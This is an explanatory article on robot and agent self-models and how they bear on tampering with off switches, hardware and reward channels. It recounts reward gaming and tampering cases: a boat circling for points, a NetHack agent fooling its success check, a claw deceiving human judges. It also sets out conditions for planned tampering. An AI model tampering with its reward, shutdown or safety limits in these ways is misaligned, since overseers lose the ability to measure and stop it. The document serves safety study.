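# How learned agents represent their own bodies and hardware, and what that means for tampering

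## What a self-model is and what counts as tampering

A self-model is a representation inside an agent that predicts something about the agent's own machinery, or about how that machinery responds to the agent's actions. Robots, animals, people and AI systems all run on physical machinery, and some of them learn a model of part of it. Engineers build self-models because a robot that can predict how its arm will move can plan a reach, and can adjust to damage if the arm stops moving as predicted. AI safety researchers are interested in self-models because an agent that can predict its own machinery might also find ways to tamper with it, meaning to interfere with it by, for instance, disabling its off switch or altering its reward signal. How much a self-model contributes to tampering is an open question, and the evidence comes from fields that rarely cite one another.

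### A cleaning robot and its self-model

A robot cleans the floors of an office. It has a battery, a camera, an off switch on its back and a counter. The counter is a small program that compares camera images and adds a point for every patch of floor that goes from dirty to clean. Learning software adjusts the robot's behaviour to make the count as high as possible. The example adapts one from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early list of research problems about accidents in machine learning.

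The robot's substrate is all the physical and computational machinery it runs on: wheels, camera, battery, processor, and the stored weights, which are the numbers that fix how its neural network behaves. The counter is also part of the substrate, since it runs on the same processor. A self-model normally covers only a small part of the substrate. The robot might predict its battery level to within a percent but contain no information about its off switch.

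An explicit self-model is a separate component that engineers or other software can query and inspect. If the cleaning robot had one for its battery, a planner could query it for a numerical estimate of the charge left after the long corridor. *Know Your Body* (2026) describes a "partial, queryable body model" for a robot that takes its commands from a general-purpose vision-language model. The body model records the robot's physical configuration, the permanent geometry of parts such as fingers, how small movements appear in the camera image, the conditions under which these estimates hold, and the source of each estimate. When the robot changes its grip on an object, the software discards its estimate of how the object is attached but keeps its model of the fingers.

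An implicit self-model is information about the substrate that is spread through a controller trained only to do tasks. The cleaning robot's steering network might slow down on a low battery although no part of the network is labelled "battery", which makes the information harder to find. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, trained simulated legged robots to walk, turn on the spot and hop, one behaviour after another, and found a group of neurons that stayed together throughout. Freezing that group while the robot learned a new behaviour did less harm than freezing an equally large group of other neurons, and damaging it did more harm. They call the group self-like but make no claim of consciousness. The experiment establishes that the controller has a stable and useful core. The claim that this core encodes the body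 is an inference, because anything else the three behaviours have in common could also persist.

Skilled movement may need no self-model of either kind. *Body schema or the body as its own best model* (Hoffmann, 2022) discusses the octopus, whose central nervous system has no known map of its body. One hypothesis is that the octopus reaches for a target by pointing the base of an arm at it, sending a bend along the arm, and stopping when the suckers touch something, so it would not have to represent the arm's length.

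Proprioception is the sensing of one's own joint angles, posture and movement. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026), a paper on soft robots, also includes sensing the forces acting on the body. The cleaning robot's wheel-rotation sensors provide proprioception. Many tasks need both the measurements from proprioception and the predictions from a self-model. For example, a humanoid robot's software locates the robot's hand by combining the current joint angles with a stored model of the lengths and angles of its links.

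Prediction error is the gap between what the self-model predicts, ŷ, and what the sensors report, y. A common measure is the squared difference, ‖y − ŷ‖². Suppose the cleaning robot predicts that the corridor will use 2% of its charge, but it uses 5%. The error is a sign that something has changed, but an ageing battery, a new carpet or a faulty gauge could have caused it. After Avtges and colleagues cut and melted parts of a soft robotic wrist, their method used a few seconds of new data to reduce the error in its force predictions by 90%. In *PredVLA* (2026), visual and proprioceptive prediction errors drive the controller of a simulated robot arm. Corrupting the proprioceptive readings hurt performance much more than partly corrupting the camera images, though the size of the effect varied a lot between tasks.

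### Three targets, and the difference between gaming and tampering

An agent tampers when, against its designers' intent, it alters the machinery that runs it, rewards it or lets people stop it. Without the condition about intent, the definition would also cover a robot that recharges its battery or wipes its lens.

The cleaning robot could tamper with three things: its off switch, its own code or hardware, and its reward channel. It could jam the off switch with a piece of plastic, though *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) notes that agents typically have an incentive either to prevent shutdown or to cause it. Removing a speed limit from its motor software would be self-modification. The reward channel is everything between the state of the floor and the number that the learning software receives. Leike and colleagues list its vulnerable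 parts as the human feedback, the observations, the code that computes the reward, and the machine register that holds the result. Amodei and colleagues explain that such tampering is possible because even an abstract score has to be computed somewhere physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with enough reach can interfere with it. Wireheading is tampering that keeps the reward signal high whether or not the floor gets cleaned. The three targets overlap, since a robot that rewrites the code that computes its reward has also modified itself.

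Most research on reward channels concerns reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next action. Training adjusts the policy to make actions followed by high reward more likely, aiming to maximise the expected sum of rewards over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gets positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The designers hope that the reward tracks the task, but the training algorithm has no other measure of success.

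An agent can therefore score well and fail at the task without altering any machinery. Dharna and colleagues retell the best-known case, from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, in which the reward was the game's own score. The trained boat never finished the race but circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed along the way, yet scored on average 20% higher than human players. The scoring code worked as written, but the agent exploited a badly specified reward, which is called reward gaming. The cleaning robot would be gaming its reward if it emptied its dust bag onto the floor and cleaned the same patch again.

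*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) formally distinguishes gaming from tampering. The reward the agent observes at time t is R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ stands for the settings of the reward function installed at that moment. The intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ\*), where Θ\* stands for the settings the designers had in mind. In gaming, Θₜ differs from Θ\* because the designers made a mistake, and the agent seeks out states where the difference raises its reward. In reward function tampering, the agent's actions change Θₜ, as when the cleaning robot rewrites its counter. The paper also describes tampering with the input to the reward function, in which the counter stays intact but the agent changes the relationship between the floor and what the counter receives, beyond the range the designers intended.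 Turning the camera is within that range, but taping a picture of a clean floor over the lens is not.

Leike and colleagues argue that a more accurate reward can in principle fix gaming, while tampering may call for stronger protection of the software and hardware that compute the reward.

The boundary between gaming and tampering is not always clear. Everitt and colleagues class input tampering as a special kind of gaming. In one case, a robotic claw trained on human judgements of video clips learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to be grasping it. Neither the claw nor the camera had been altered, but the judges mistook what they saw for a grasp. Researchers also draw the line in different places. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that combines eleven datasets on reward hacking (the usual umbrella term for gaming and tampering), classes overwriting a grading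 function as reward tampering but modifying tests as "evaluation gaming". In the sense used here, editing a test is tampering if the test determines the reward. Comparing tampering rates across studies therefore requires checking what each study counted.

### Four conditions for planned tampering

For an agent to tamper deliberately, as a step in a plan, four things have to be true of it:

1. It represents the part in question.
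2. It represents that part as its own.
3. It knows an action that would change the part.
4. It would gain by the change, under the goal it has.

The list was made for this reference to organize the evidence and is not an established test. "Knows" and "represents" mean that the agent's internal model contains the information and that the agent can use it to choose actions. They do not imply that the agent is conscious.

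The cleaning robot's camera may pick out its off switch as a red button in the mirror of the office lift, and its map may store the button as an object. The map then represents the part, but the robot represents it as its own only if its model links the button to its own stopping. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) studies how a robot can recognise its body as its own. The robot learned to tell its body from others and built a three-dimensional model of it, which was accurate enough for the robot to copy human poses with a mean error of 36 millimetres on a body 1.32 metres tall. The model covers only shape, and people had to hold the robot up or otherwise support it while it copied the poses. An off switch is harder to learn about than an arm, because a robot can move its arm thousands of times and watch the result, but it stops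 observing each time the switch is pressed.

A robot that can predict a change to its hardware may not know any action that would cause or prevent it. For example, it may predict exactly when its battery will fail but have no means of replacing it. Even a robot that knows how to change its hardware has no reason to do so unless the change serves its goal. Everitt and colleagues give a simple exception to the usual incentive to tamper with a reward function. If the function already assigns the maximum reward to every state, the agent gains nothing by tampering with it.

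Of these conditions, a self-model can supply the representation of the part, the link to the agent itself, and some of the knowledge of how the part responds to action. It does not supply the gain, which depends on the agent's goal and on how that goal treats changes to the machinery. Everitt and colleagues analyse the gain formally, saying that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. This definition does not require the agent to represent anything, so an agent can have an incentive to tamper long before it could plan to. They leave open what kind of agent could exploit such an incentive and quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "competence often precedes comprehension".

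Trial and error can produce tampering even when none of the first three conditions is met. Suppose the cleaning robot's counter penalises visible dirt, and the robot bumps into a shelf, knocking a cloth over the lens. The counter registers no dirt, so the reward rises. The training algorithm then makes whatever the robot did just before a little more likely. After enough repetitions, the robot drives into the shelf every morning, even though its network contains no representation of the cloth, the lens or the counter.

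Something close to this happened in the computer game NetHack. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to find a character called the Oracle several levels down a dungeon. It reached an unprecedented success rate of 40% by staying on the first level and killing and eating a yellow mold, which makes the player's character hallucinate. Every monster on the screen then changes its appearance at random, and sooner or later one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, which the program that checked for success accepted. The agent had corrupted the input to its reward, but nothing suggests that it modelled the check. Earlier learning methods had not found the trick, and the researchers who trained the agent suspected that its stronger drive to explore had led it to rarer parts of the game. If they are right, better exploration can raise the risk of tampering without any gain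 in self-knowledge.

The four conditions therefore concern only planned tampering. Trial-and-error tampering has to happen by chance and increase the agent's reward before training can reinforce it, so developers who inspect the agent's behaviour have an opportunity to notice it. An agent that meets all four conditions could tamper successfully on the first attempt. Removing an agent's self-model might prevent planned tampering but would not affect the trial-and-error kind.

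### What each kind of evidence can show

Robot experiments give the clearest view of a self-model. Hoffmann (2020) points out in *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* that engineers design the body models of conventional robots and have complete access to them, which nobody has with a brain. An experimenter can bend a joint and check directly whether the model has changed. Recovery from damage is weaker evidence, because a robot can walk again without updating a self-model. Avtges and colleagues distinguish self-modelling from control adaptation, in which a robot finds a new way of moving that works without first modelling its own configuration. The same ambiguity arises in animal experiments, where researchers can't read the model directly and rely on behaviour and recordings from the nervous system. Both kinds of experiment nearly always study limbs, so applying their results to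 off switches and reward counters requires extrapolation.

Clinical and imaging studies can show that a person's representation of the body differs from the body itself, as when people feel that a rubber hand is their own. These studies provide less information about the mechanisms involved. Two central terms in this literature are body schema, the sensorimotor representation that guides action, and body image, which includes perceptions of and beliefs about one's body. Hoffmann calls both umbrella notions for a range of observed phenomena, which researchers have not traced to specific mechanisms, so it would be a mistake to treat either as a component that one could look for in a machine.

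Mathematical theory can show what follows from stated assumptions for every agent that satisfies them, including agents nobody can build yet. Its weakness is the assumptions. The causal diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use can rule out an incentive to tamper, but they cannot establish that one is present. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) raise a deeper difficulty in *Embedded Agency*. The standard theories of rational action place the agent outside its environment, like a player in front of a video game, so it never has to reason about itself. A real agent is made of the same stuff as its environment and is smaller than it, so results about an agent outside its environment do not automatically apply.

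Experiments on trained agents can show that a particular training method leads to tampering. The experimenters wrote the reward code, so they can compare the reward the agent received with the reward they intended. But they have usually also put the opportunity to tamper within the agent's reach, so the results are a poor guide to how often tampering would occur elsewhere. Experimenters also cannot tell from a high rate of tampering whether the agent planned it, unless they test the agent in a situation it never met in training.

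Language models are the hardest to interpret, because their training text is full of descriptions of robots, computers and language models. In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Robots* (2025), a model received a mobile robot's sensor data and had to work out what kind of thing it was. Its answers scored 3.27 out of 5 on average. It recognised a mobile robot but could not identify which one. The paper cautions that such rating scales "do not demonstrate the construct itself". Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies for whether each measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. None did well on the last question. On situational awareness, which includes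 a model's knowledge of itself, they found that the evidence weighed slightly against the property, and the two positive studies could not separate self-knowledge from memorised text. The models in the review date from mid-2025 or earlier, so its conclusions are more about the quality of the tests than about what current models can do. To avoid the memorisation problem, a test has to ask about something no training text could contain, such as a change the experimenters made to the model's weights after training.

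## Robots that learn an explicit model of their own body

An experimenter can alter a robot's body after the robot has modelled it, so tests of robots avoid the problem that memorised text causes in tests of language models. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson ran such a test at Cornell University in 2006 with a four-legged robot. The robot inferred the arrangement of its limbs from sixteen movements and used this model to plan a gait. When the experimenters removed the lower part of one leg, the robot revised the model and planned a different gait.

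### Fifteen guesses and sixteen movements

The robot had eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint, and two sensors for the tilt of its main body. Its software started with no description of how the parts fitted together, and any flat arrangement of eight limbs was possible, including chains and branching trees. Each candidate self-model was a small physics simulation of one such body. The procedure ran as follows:

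1. The robot makes an arbitrary movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The software searches for 15 candidate bodies that would have tilted in the same way, using a search with a random element.
3. It tries out possible next movements on all 15 candidates in simulation and picks the one on which their predictions disagree most.
4. The robot performs that movement, and the software returns to step 2 with the extra data.
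5. After 16 rounds, the software takes the most accurate candidate and searches in simulation for a sequence of movements that carries that body forward. The robot then performs the sequence.

The joint sensors only confirmed that the motors had reached the commanded angles, so all the evidence about the body's shape came from two tilt readings. One run used about 250,000 simulations but only 16 physical movements. Robots that recover by physical trial and error alone had needed hundreds or thousands of tests.

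A small example shows why step 3 helps. Three candidates remain, and the software is comparing two movements. The candidates predict tilts of 10, 11 and 10 degrees for the first movement, and 5, 20 and −8 degrees for the second. Their disagreement can be measured by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean prediction. It is about 0.2 for the first movement and about 131 for the second, so the software chooses the second. If the body then tilts by 18 degrees, the candidates' errors are 13, 2 and 26 degrees, and the second candidate is clearly the best. The first movement would have been less useful because the candidates' predictions for it differ by at most one degree, which sensor noise could hide.

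The researchers compared this method with two simpler ones that used the same number of physical movements and about as much computation. They ran each method 30 times before the damage and 30 times after.

| | Random movements, modelling once at the end | Random movements, modelling after each | Movements chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the right arrangement of limbs | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
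| Mean model error before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Mean error in the length of the damaged leg | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

A gap of 13 to 8 in 30 runs could be due to chance. The error figures are stronger evidence, because the differences are large compared with the variation between runs. Before the damage, modelling after every random movement was no better than modelling once at the end, which suggests the benefit came from choosing the movements well. Even the best method got the arrangement of limbs wrong in 17 of 30 runs.

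A robot that starts without knowing its own shape cannot directly check its model of its body, so the researchers tested whether disagreement among the candidate models could indicate their error. Across the 30 runs of the full method, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.425, where 1 would mean that both put the runs in the same order. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in rank. Candidates that agree are somewhat more likely to be right, but they can also all be wrong in the same way.

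The team used agreement to pick the most promising of the 30 runs and tested walking only with that run's model. The software used the model to design 30 gaits, and the physical robot carried out all of them. The distances it travelled did not exactly match the predictions, which the researchers attributed mostly to friction and to symmetrical postures whose outcome is hard to predict. Still, the gaits showed a clear forward trend, unlike 30 random behaviours.

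The damaged-leg test was narrower than the first. The researchers kept the arrangement of limbs the robot had already inferred and let only the limb sizes change. The software therefore had to estimate each limb's current length, and it could not have represented a jammed joint or an extra limb.

### Learning the shape of a body from images

Later self-models describe the whole volume of the body. An occupancy model answers one kind of query: if the joints were at these angles, would the body fill this point in space? It is a function

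f(x, y, z, θ₁, …, θₙ) → p

where x, y and z locate the point, the θs are the joint angles, and p is the probability that the body fills the point. A neural network learns the function from images of the robot in many poses. For an arm with four joints it takes seven numbers as input.

The software draws the arm in a new pose by holding the angles fixed and querying the function at thousands of points. It checks for a collision by querying the same function at the points an obstacle occupies. It plans a reach by holding the target point fixed and adjusting the angles until the model predicts that the hand will be there. Because the network is differentiable, the software can calculate how a small change in each angle would affect the prediction instead of guessing.

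Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, trained a model of this kind for a table-mounted arm surrounded by five depth cameras. The network outputs a signed distance to the robot's nearest surface instead of a probability, so a value of zero means the point lies on the surface. The physical arm moved through 7,888 random poses over roughly 17 hours. The model was accurate to about one percent of the workspace and took up 1.1 megabytes. In 100 simulated tasks with an obstacle, a planner using the model found 95 paths predicted to be free of collisions, and 92 of them were.

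The network trained on random movement unrelated to any particular task, but it learned things that were useful for tasks. The researchers took the part of the network that processes joint angles and trained a small addition to predict the position of the arm's tip. The error was about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for an identical network they trained from scratch.

Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, used one ordinary camera instead of five calibrated depth cameras. A single flat picture does not reveal depth, but the first two joints of their robot's arm turn everything above them, so turning the arm in front of a fixed camera gives much the same views as moving a camera around a fixed arm. The software uses the angles of those two joints to convert between the arm's rotation and the equivalent camera movement.

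The researchers collected 12,000 images of 100 by 100 pixels, used 10,000 for training and validation, and kept 2,000 for testing. The software reduces each image to a silhouette. For every pixel, it samples 64 points along the line of sight, and at each point the network predicts a density σ (how far the body fills the point) and a visibility α (whether the camera can see it). The predicted brightness of the pixel is the sum of σ × α over the 64 points. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted silhouette and the real one, so it doesn't require the arm's three-dimensional shape as input. Early in training, the network tended to predict a black image because most pixels are background. The researchers restarted the runs in which this happened and trained at first on only the middle of each image.

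### Prediction error as a sign of damage

When a robot's body changes, its self-model keeps predicting the old body. After Hu and colleagues replaced one link of their robot arm with a bent one, the predicted silhouettes no longer matched the camera images. If such a bend moved a piece of the arm that covers 200 pixels, the prediction would wrongly show arm in 200 pixels and background in another 200, which is a mean squared error of 0.04 in a 10,000-pixel image. The researchers then retrained the model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images of the bent arm, and its predictions became more accurate as retraining continued.

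Chen and colleagues ran their model backwards to find the cause of such an error. In one test they unplugged the data cable of one of the arm's motors, which left the joint stuck at 90 degrees. In another they attached a plastic stick to the arm's tip. In both cases the software first compared the current prediction error with the error on the intact body. It then searched for the joint angles that best explained the body it now observed, and compared them with the commanded angles. With the motor unplugged, the inferred angle of that joint stayed near 90 degrees whatever the command, which indicated that the motor had failed. With the stick attached, all the inferred angles matched the commands, so the software attributed the error to a change in shape. Retraining the model on about 50 new observations took around eight minutes.

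This diagnosis has only two possible outcomes, both of which the researchers defined in advance, and they left cases with both kinds of damage to future work. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) allows more outcomes. It uses a string of ones and zeros, with a section for each leg, to record which limbs are lost or faulty. The damaged robot walks with its usual gait while a motion sensor on its body takes readings, and the software simulates the robot with various likely kinds of damage. The method avoids random test movements because they could damage the robot further. The 2006 robot kept this risk low by making only sixteen movements.

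Avtges and colleagues, whose soft wrist adapted to cuts and burns within seconds, made damage an input to the self-model. Each of the wrist's actuators is a lattice that can be damaged in 54 distinct ways, and the researchers assume that it stops working once it is damaged in more than three of these ways. This leaves 26,289 possible damaged states. One network compresses a damaged state into three numbers. Another uses those numbers and the actuator's measured displacement to predict six components of force and torque. The software adapts to unfamiliar damage without retraining either network. It makes predictions for a range of representative damaged states and finds the weighted mixture that best fits a few seconds of readings. For this comparison, it needs either true force measurements or a known weight for the wrist to lift.

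Prediction error can also come from a model that covers more than the body. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) describes a twelve-joint legged robot that learns to predict its own motion from a single first-person camera, with no prior information about its shape. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) uses a world model, a network that predicts how the robot and its surroundings will change. In one test, the researchers halved the gear ratio of a randomly chosen joint in a simulated walking figure. The reward dropped, and the software detected the change and began retraining. Within 10,000 steps, about two minutes of simulated time, most measures were heading back to their earlier values.

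An alarm based on prediction error will also go off when the sensors are at fault. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of robots that keep learning after deployment, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) attribute this difficulty to the body both undergoing the changes and providing the measurements used to detect them. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) measured the problem in the one-camera method. They repeated the experiment with the original images and with a newly printed arm. When they then degraded the images with blur, black and white specks, or random variations in brightness, the error rose three- to fivefold.

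On clean images, the self-model's error was roughly 0.006, compared with 0.010 for retrieving the training image with the most similar joint angles and 0.028 for choosing an image at random. A threefold rise in error therefore makes the self-model worse than retrieval, and a fivefold rise makes it about as bad as random choice. A dirty lens could make a robot wrongly detect a bent arm. Filters brought the error back to near normal, but Rezvani and colleagues matched each filter to a type of noise they had added themselves.

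Another problem is that the original method relies on a plain backdrop to find the arm by its colour. In front of leaves, pigeons or an ordinary laboratory, the region it picked out had an overlap score of only 0.15 to 0.25 with the real arm. The score is the shared area divided by the combined area, so 1 is perfect. A network trained to outline the robot scored 0.67 to 0.71.

Prediction error registers a change in a robot's machinery regardless of who made it or why. Avtges and colleagues treat a glued repair exactly like a cut. Similarly, if a technician lowered a robot's gear ratio to keep it slow near children, the robot would get the same signal as from a worn motor, and software built to restore performance might learn to work around the restriction. None of these experiments tested that case. The robot would not be disabling or rewriting the restriction, so this falls short of jamming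 an off switch, but it could defeat the restriction's purpose without any goal of resisting people.

### Telling its own body from another

All the camera-based models described so far assume that the only body in the picture is the robot's own. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, the June 2026 study of a humanoid that learned a model of its own shape, drops this assumption. A fixed camera recorded a humanoid with 29 joints alongside either a person or an identical robot. The researchers used 25,667 real images with a person and 9,000 simulated images with a second robot. Ready-made software outlined the two bodies in each image, but the training data didn't indicate which was the robot's own.

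The method relies on timing. The robot's joint angles at a given moment match one of the two bodies in the image from that moment, and they are unlikely to match either body in an image from another time. One network converts the joint angles and the robot's heading into a short list of numbers, and another network does the same for each outline. The similarity between the joint angles and outline k is sₖ, and the software turns the similarities into weights:

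αₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ))

The constant τ sets how strongly the weighting favours the better match. If the similarities are 0.90 and 0.88 and τ is 0.003, the value used in the study, the better match gets a weight of about 0.999. If τ is 0.3, the weights are 0.52 and 0.48. Training blends the two outlines according to their weights, then makes the blend more similar to the joint angles from the same moment and less similar to those from other moments. A bystander moves independently of the robot's joints, so weighting the bystander's outline more heavily makes the match worse. Over many images, the weight shifts to the robot's own body. With τ at 0.3, accuracy in the test with a person fell to 69%.

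At the setting used in the study, the system picked the right body in 99.69% of test images with a person and 99.50% of those with an identical robot. The second figure is more informative because identical robots cannot be told apart by appearance. The researchers also gave the images and joint angles to general vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Guessing would score 50%.

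| | With a person | With an identical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trained matching system | 99.69% | 99.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |

LLaVA scored 77%, but it did worse when the other body was also a robot, so it may have been picking out the robot by its appearance. The comparison is also uneven, because the matching system trained on thousands of images of this robot and the general models had no such training. The results show that the general models could not link joint angles to a visible body without preparation, but not whether they could learn to.

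The study defines the self as the visible body whose configuration changes in agreement with the robot's internal state. For a robot, this is a workable version of the second condition for planned tampering, that the agent represents a part as its own. The definition cannot distinguish the robot from a twin making the same movements at the same time. The tests never included this case because the simulated pairs combined poses at random.

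After the system had identified the robot's body, the researchers used the robot's outlines to train an occupancy model. To test how much the identification step mattered, they swapped some of those outlines for the other body's and measured how well the resulting model overlapped with the real robot.

| Training outlines that showed the right body | Overlap score of the self-model |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.902 |
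| 90% | 0.867 |
| 80% | 0.770 |
| 70% | 0.716 |
| 60% | 0.522 |
| 50% | 0.107 |

With a few wrong outlines, the model kept the robot's shape but added a faint second body where the bystander stood. With more wrong outlines, the predicted body blurred, and at 50% almost nothing usable remained of either body. When the system chose the outlines itself, the model scored 0.902, the same as with perfect labels.

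The physical tests used a small night-light that comes on when touched. A person placed it at different spots on a table, and the software adjusted the seven joint angles of the left arm until the model predicted that the hand would be at the light. The hand came within 100 mm of the target in 44 of 50 trials. That threshold is generous, but the hand is about 140 mm long and could switch on the light from there. The average closest distance was 51 mm. In a harder test, the robot put its arm through a round 200 mm hole in a board in 10 of 14 attempts.

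### A model that looks right can still be wrong

Most of these studies judge a self-model at least partly by how well its pictures match the camera's. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, tested whether that is enough. Their model stores each joint explicitly as a screw axis, the line in space that the joint turns around or slides along. The software finds the position of any part of the robot by combining the motions of all the joints between it and the base:

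T(q) = exp(ξ₁q₁) · exp(ξ₂q₂) · … · exp(ξₙqₙ)

Here ξⱼ describes the axis of joint j and qⱼ is its current angle or displacement. An engineer can read the axes directly and replace them without changing the rest of the model, which is hard to do with an ordinary neural network.

The researchers made two models of a simulated seven-jointed arm that differed only in their axes. The first model's axes came from fitting camera images, and the second's from measured positions of the hand. The two models produced almost equally good images, differing by 0.55 decibels on a standard measure of picture quality. But the first model misplaced the hand by 34.19 mm on average, compared with 2.49 mm for the second. When the researchers changed the background from white to black, the first model scored slightly better than the second on picture quality.

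Pictures can hide such errors because some movements barely change what a camera sees. For example, one link of the arm is nearly a plain cylinder, which looks the same when it rotates about its own axis. Checks inside the model also failed to reveal the errors. When the software planned a reach, both models predicted that the hand would end up about 0.03 mm from the target, but the simulated arm missed by 2.3 mm with one and 7.6 mm with the other. On a real six-jointed arm, the self-model with measured axes had a median error of 6.4 mm in predicting the hand's position, compared with 11.7 mm for a calibrated standard model. However, on the 12 reaching targets that both completed, the standard model was more accurate, with an error of 4.8 mm compared with 6.0 mm for the self-model.

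Explicit self-models are attractive for safety inspection partly because they can be displayed. Rao (2022), in *A self-aware robot taught itself how to use its body*, gives the example of a robot whose model makes its arm too short. Its handlers could see the mistake and stop the robot before it hit a bystander. A three-centimetre error in a hand's position might not be visible in such a display, so inspectors also need measurements from outside the model. Such errors would also affect a robot planning to interfere with its own hardware, since a plan that works in its model can still miss.

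### What these models leave out

Occupancy models don't represent weight, balance or contact. The soft wrist shows that a learned self-model can include forces, at least for a single component.

None of the explicit body models in these studies represents a processor, a power supply, an off switch or a reward signal. An occupancy model takes only joint angles and a point in space as input, so the battery could run flat without changing the model's output. An off switch on the robot's back would appear in the model only as a small bump that moves with the torso, with no information about what pressing it does. Similarly, the method that chose movements by disagreement among its candidate models can investigate only what those candidates describe, and in 2006 they were all arrangements of limbs.

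Broader definitions of the body have about the same limit. Nguyen and colleagues define the body of a humanoid that operates for years as whatever part of its configuration the software can access, and they list calibration, shape, sensors and actuators. A world model can come closer to representing the reward channel, because many world models are trained to predict reward. But a model can predict that a fall will lower the reward without representing the code that computes that reward.

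These models can supply the movements needed for planned tampering. In the humanoid experiment, people gave the software the position of a night-light, and the self-model was used to work out how to touch it. The calculation would be the same for an off switch. But the robot would also need to know that the switch stops it and have a goal that being stopped would affect, and a body model provides neither. Bongard, who did not take part in the 2022 study that Rao was reporting on, told Rao that a robot able to model itself using few resources could also model "someone reaching for your off switch". None of these experiments tested that prediction about future systems.

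If engineers extended self-models to switches and power supplies, a robot using the 2006 method would tend to press a button when its candidate models predicted different effects, because the result would be informative. It would do this even without any preference about being switched off. Nguyen and colleagues report that current safeguards for self-updating robots largely do not cover changes to the body model, so a robot could adopt a new model of its own hardware with little independent checking.

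## Robots that recover from damage without an explicit body model

A robot that loses a leg and walks again a minute later may have inferred that the leg is gone, or it may have found a gait that works without it, without its software recording what changed. The four-legged robot of 2006 revised its body model before planning a new gait. Several later methods skip that revision and recover faster, so recovery alone is weak evidence that a robot represents its own body.

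### Recovery by trial

Sylvain Koos, Antoine Cully and Jean-Baptiste Mouret published an algorithm called T-Resilience in 2013. It uses a simulation of the intact robot and never corrects it. The software searches for gaits that work well in the simulation and occasionally tests one on the damaged robot. It uses the differences between the real and simulated results to learn to predict how large the difference will be for untried gaits. It then looks for gaits that do well in the simulation and have a small predicted difference. A gait that puts weight on a broken leg works in the simulation but fails on the ground, so the software avoids similar gaits. The robot ends up limping on its good legs, although no part of the software identifies the broken one.

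On a six-legged robot with missing legs, broken legs or failed motors, T-Resilience needed 25 physical tests and about 20 minutes to find a new gait. Its gaits were substantially better than those the 2006 self-modelling method found on the same robot. The 2006 method has to identify the damage before it can plan a gait, and the right description may not be among its candidates. T-Resilience only needs its model of the undamaged robot to still be accurate for some gaits.

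Cully and Mouret then moved most of the computation to before the damage. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used another six-legged robot and the following procedure:

1. The software sorts gaits by how much of the time each leg touches the ground. With five levels for each of six legs, there are 15,625 types of gait.
2. It simulates 40 million gaits on a model of the intact robot and keeps the fastest of each type. This produces a map of about 13,000 gaits, each with a predicted speed, and takes about two weeks on one computer.
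3. When the robot slows down, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures how far it gets in five seconds.
4. The software corrects its predictions for that gait and similar ones, then picks the next gait to try, with a small bonus for gaits whose speed is uncertain.
5. The search stops when a tested gait reaches 90% of the best speed still predicted anywhere in the map.

After the first test, the corrected prediction for a gait x is approximately

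μ(x) = P(x) + k(x, a) × (m − P(a))

where a is the gait the robot tried, P is the map's original prediction, m is the measured speed, and k is the similarity of the two gaits, from 0 to 1. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for the first gait and the robot manages 0.05. A similar gait (k = 0.8) with a prediction of 0.29 drops to 0.09. A very different gait (k = 0.05) with a prediction of 0.24 drops only to about 0.23, so the robot tries that one next. One failure can therefore rule out a whole family of gaits that depend on the same leg.

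The researchers ran 240 experiments on the physical robot. The table gives median speeds in metres per second and compares the search with a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
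| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Recovery from the four kinds of damage took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds. When the researchers ran a standard version of the same search without the map, directly on the 36 numbers that define a gait, it found no working gaits. The method therefore relies heavily on a model of the intact body, but it never builds a model of the damaged one.

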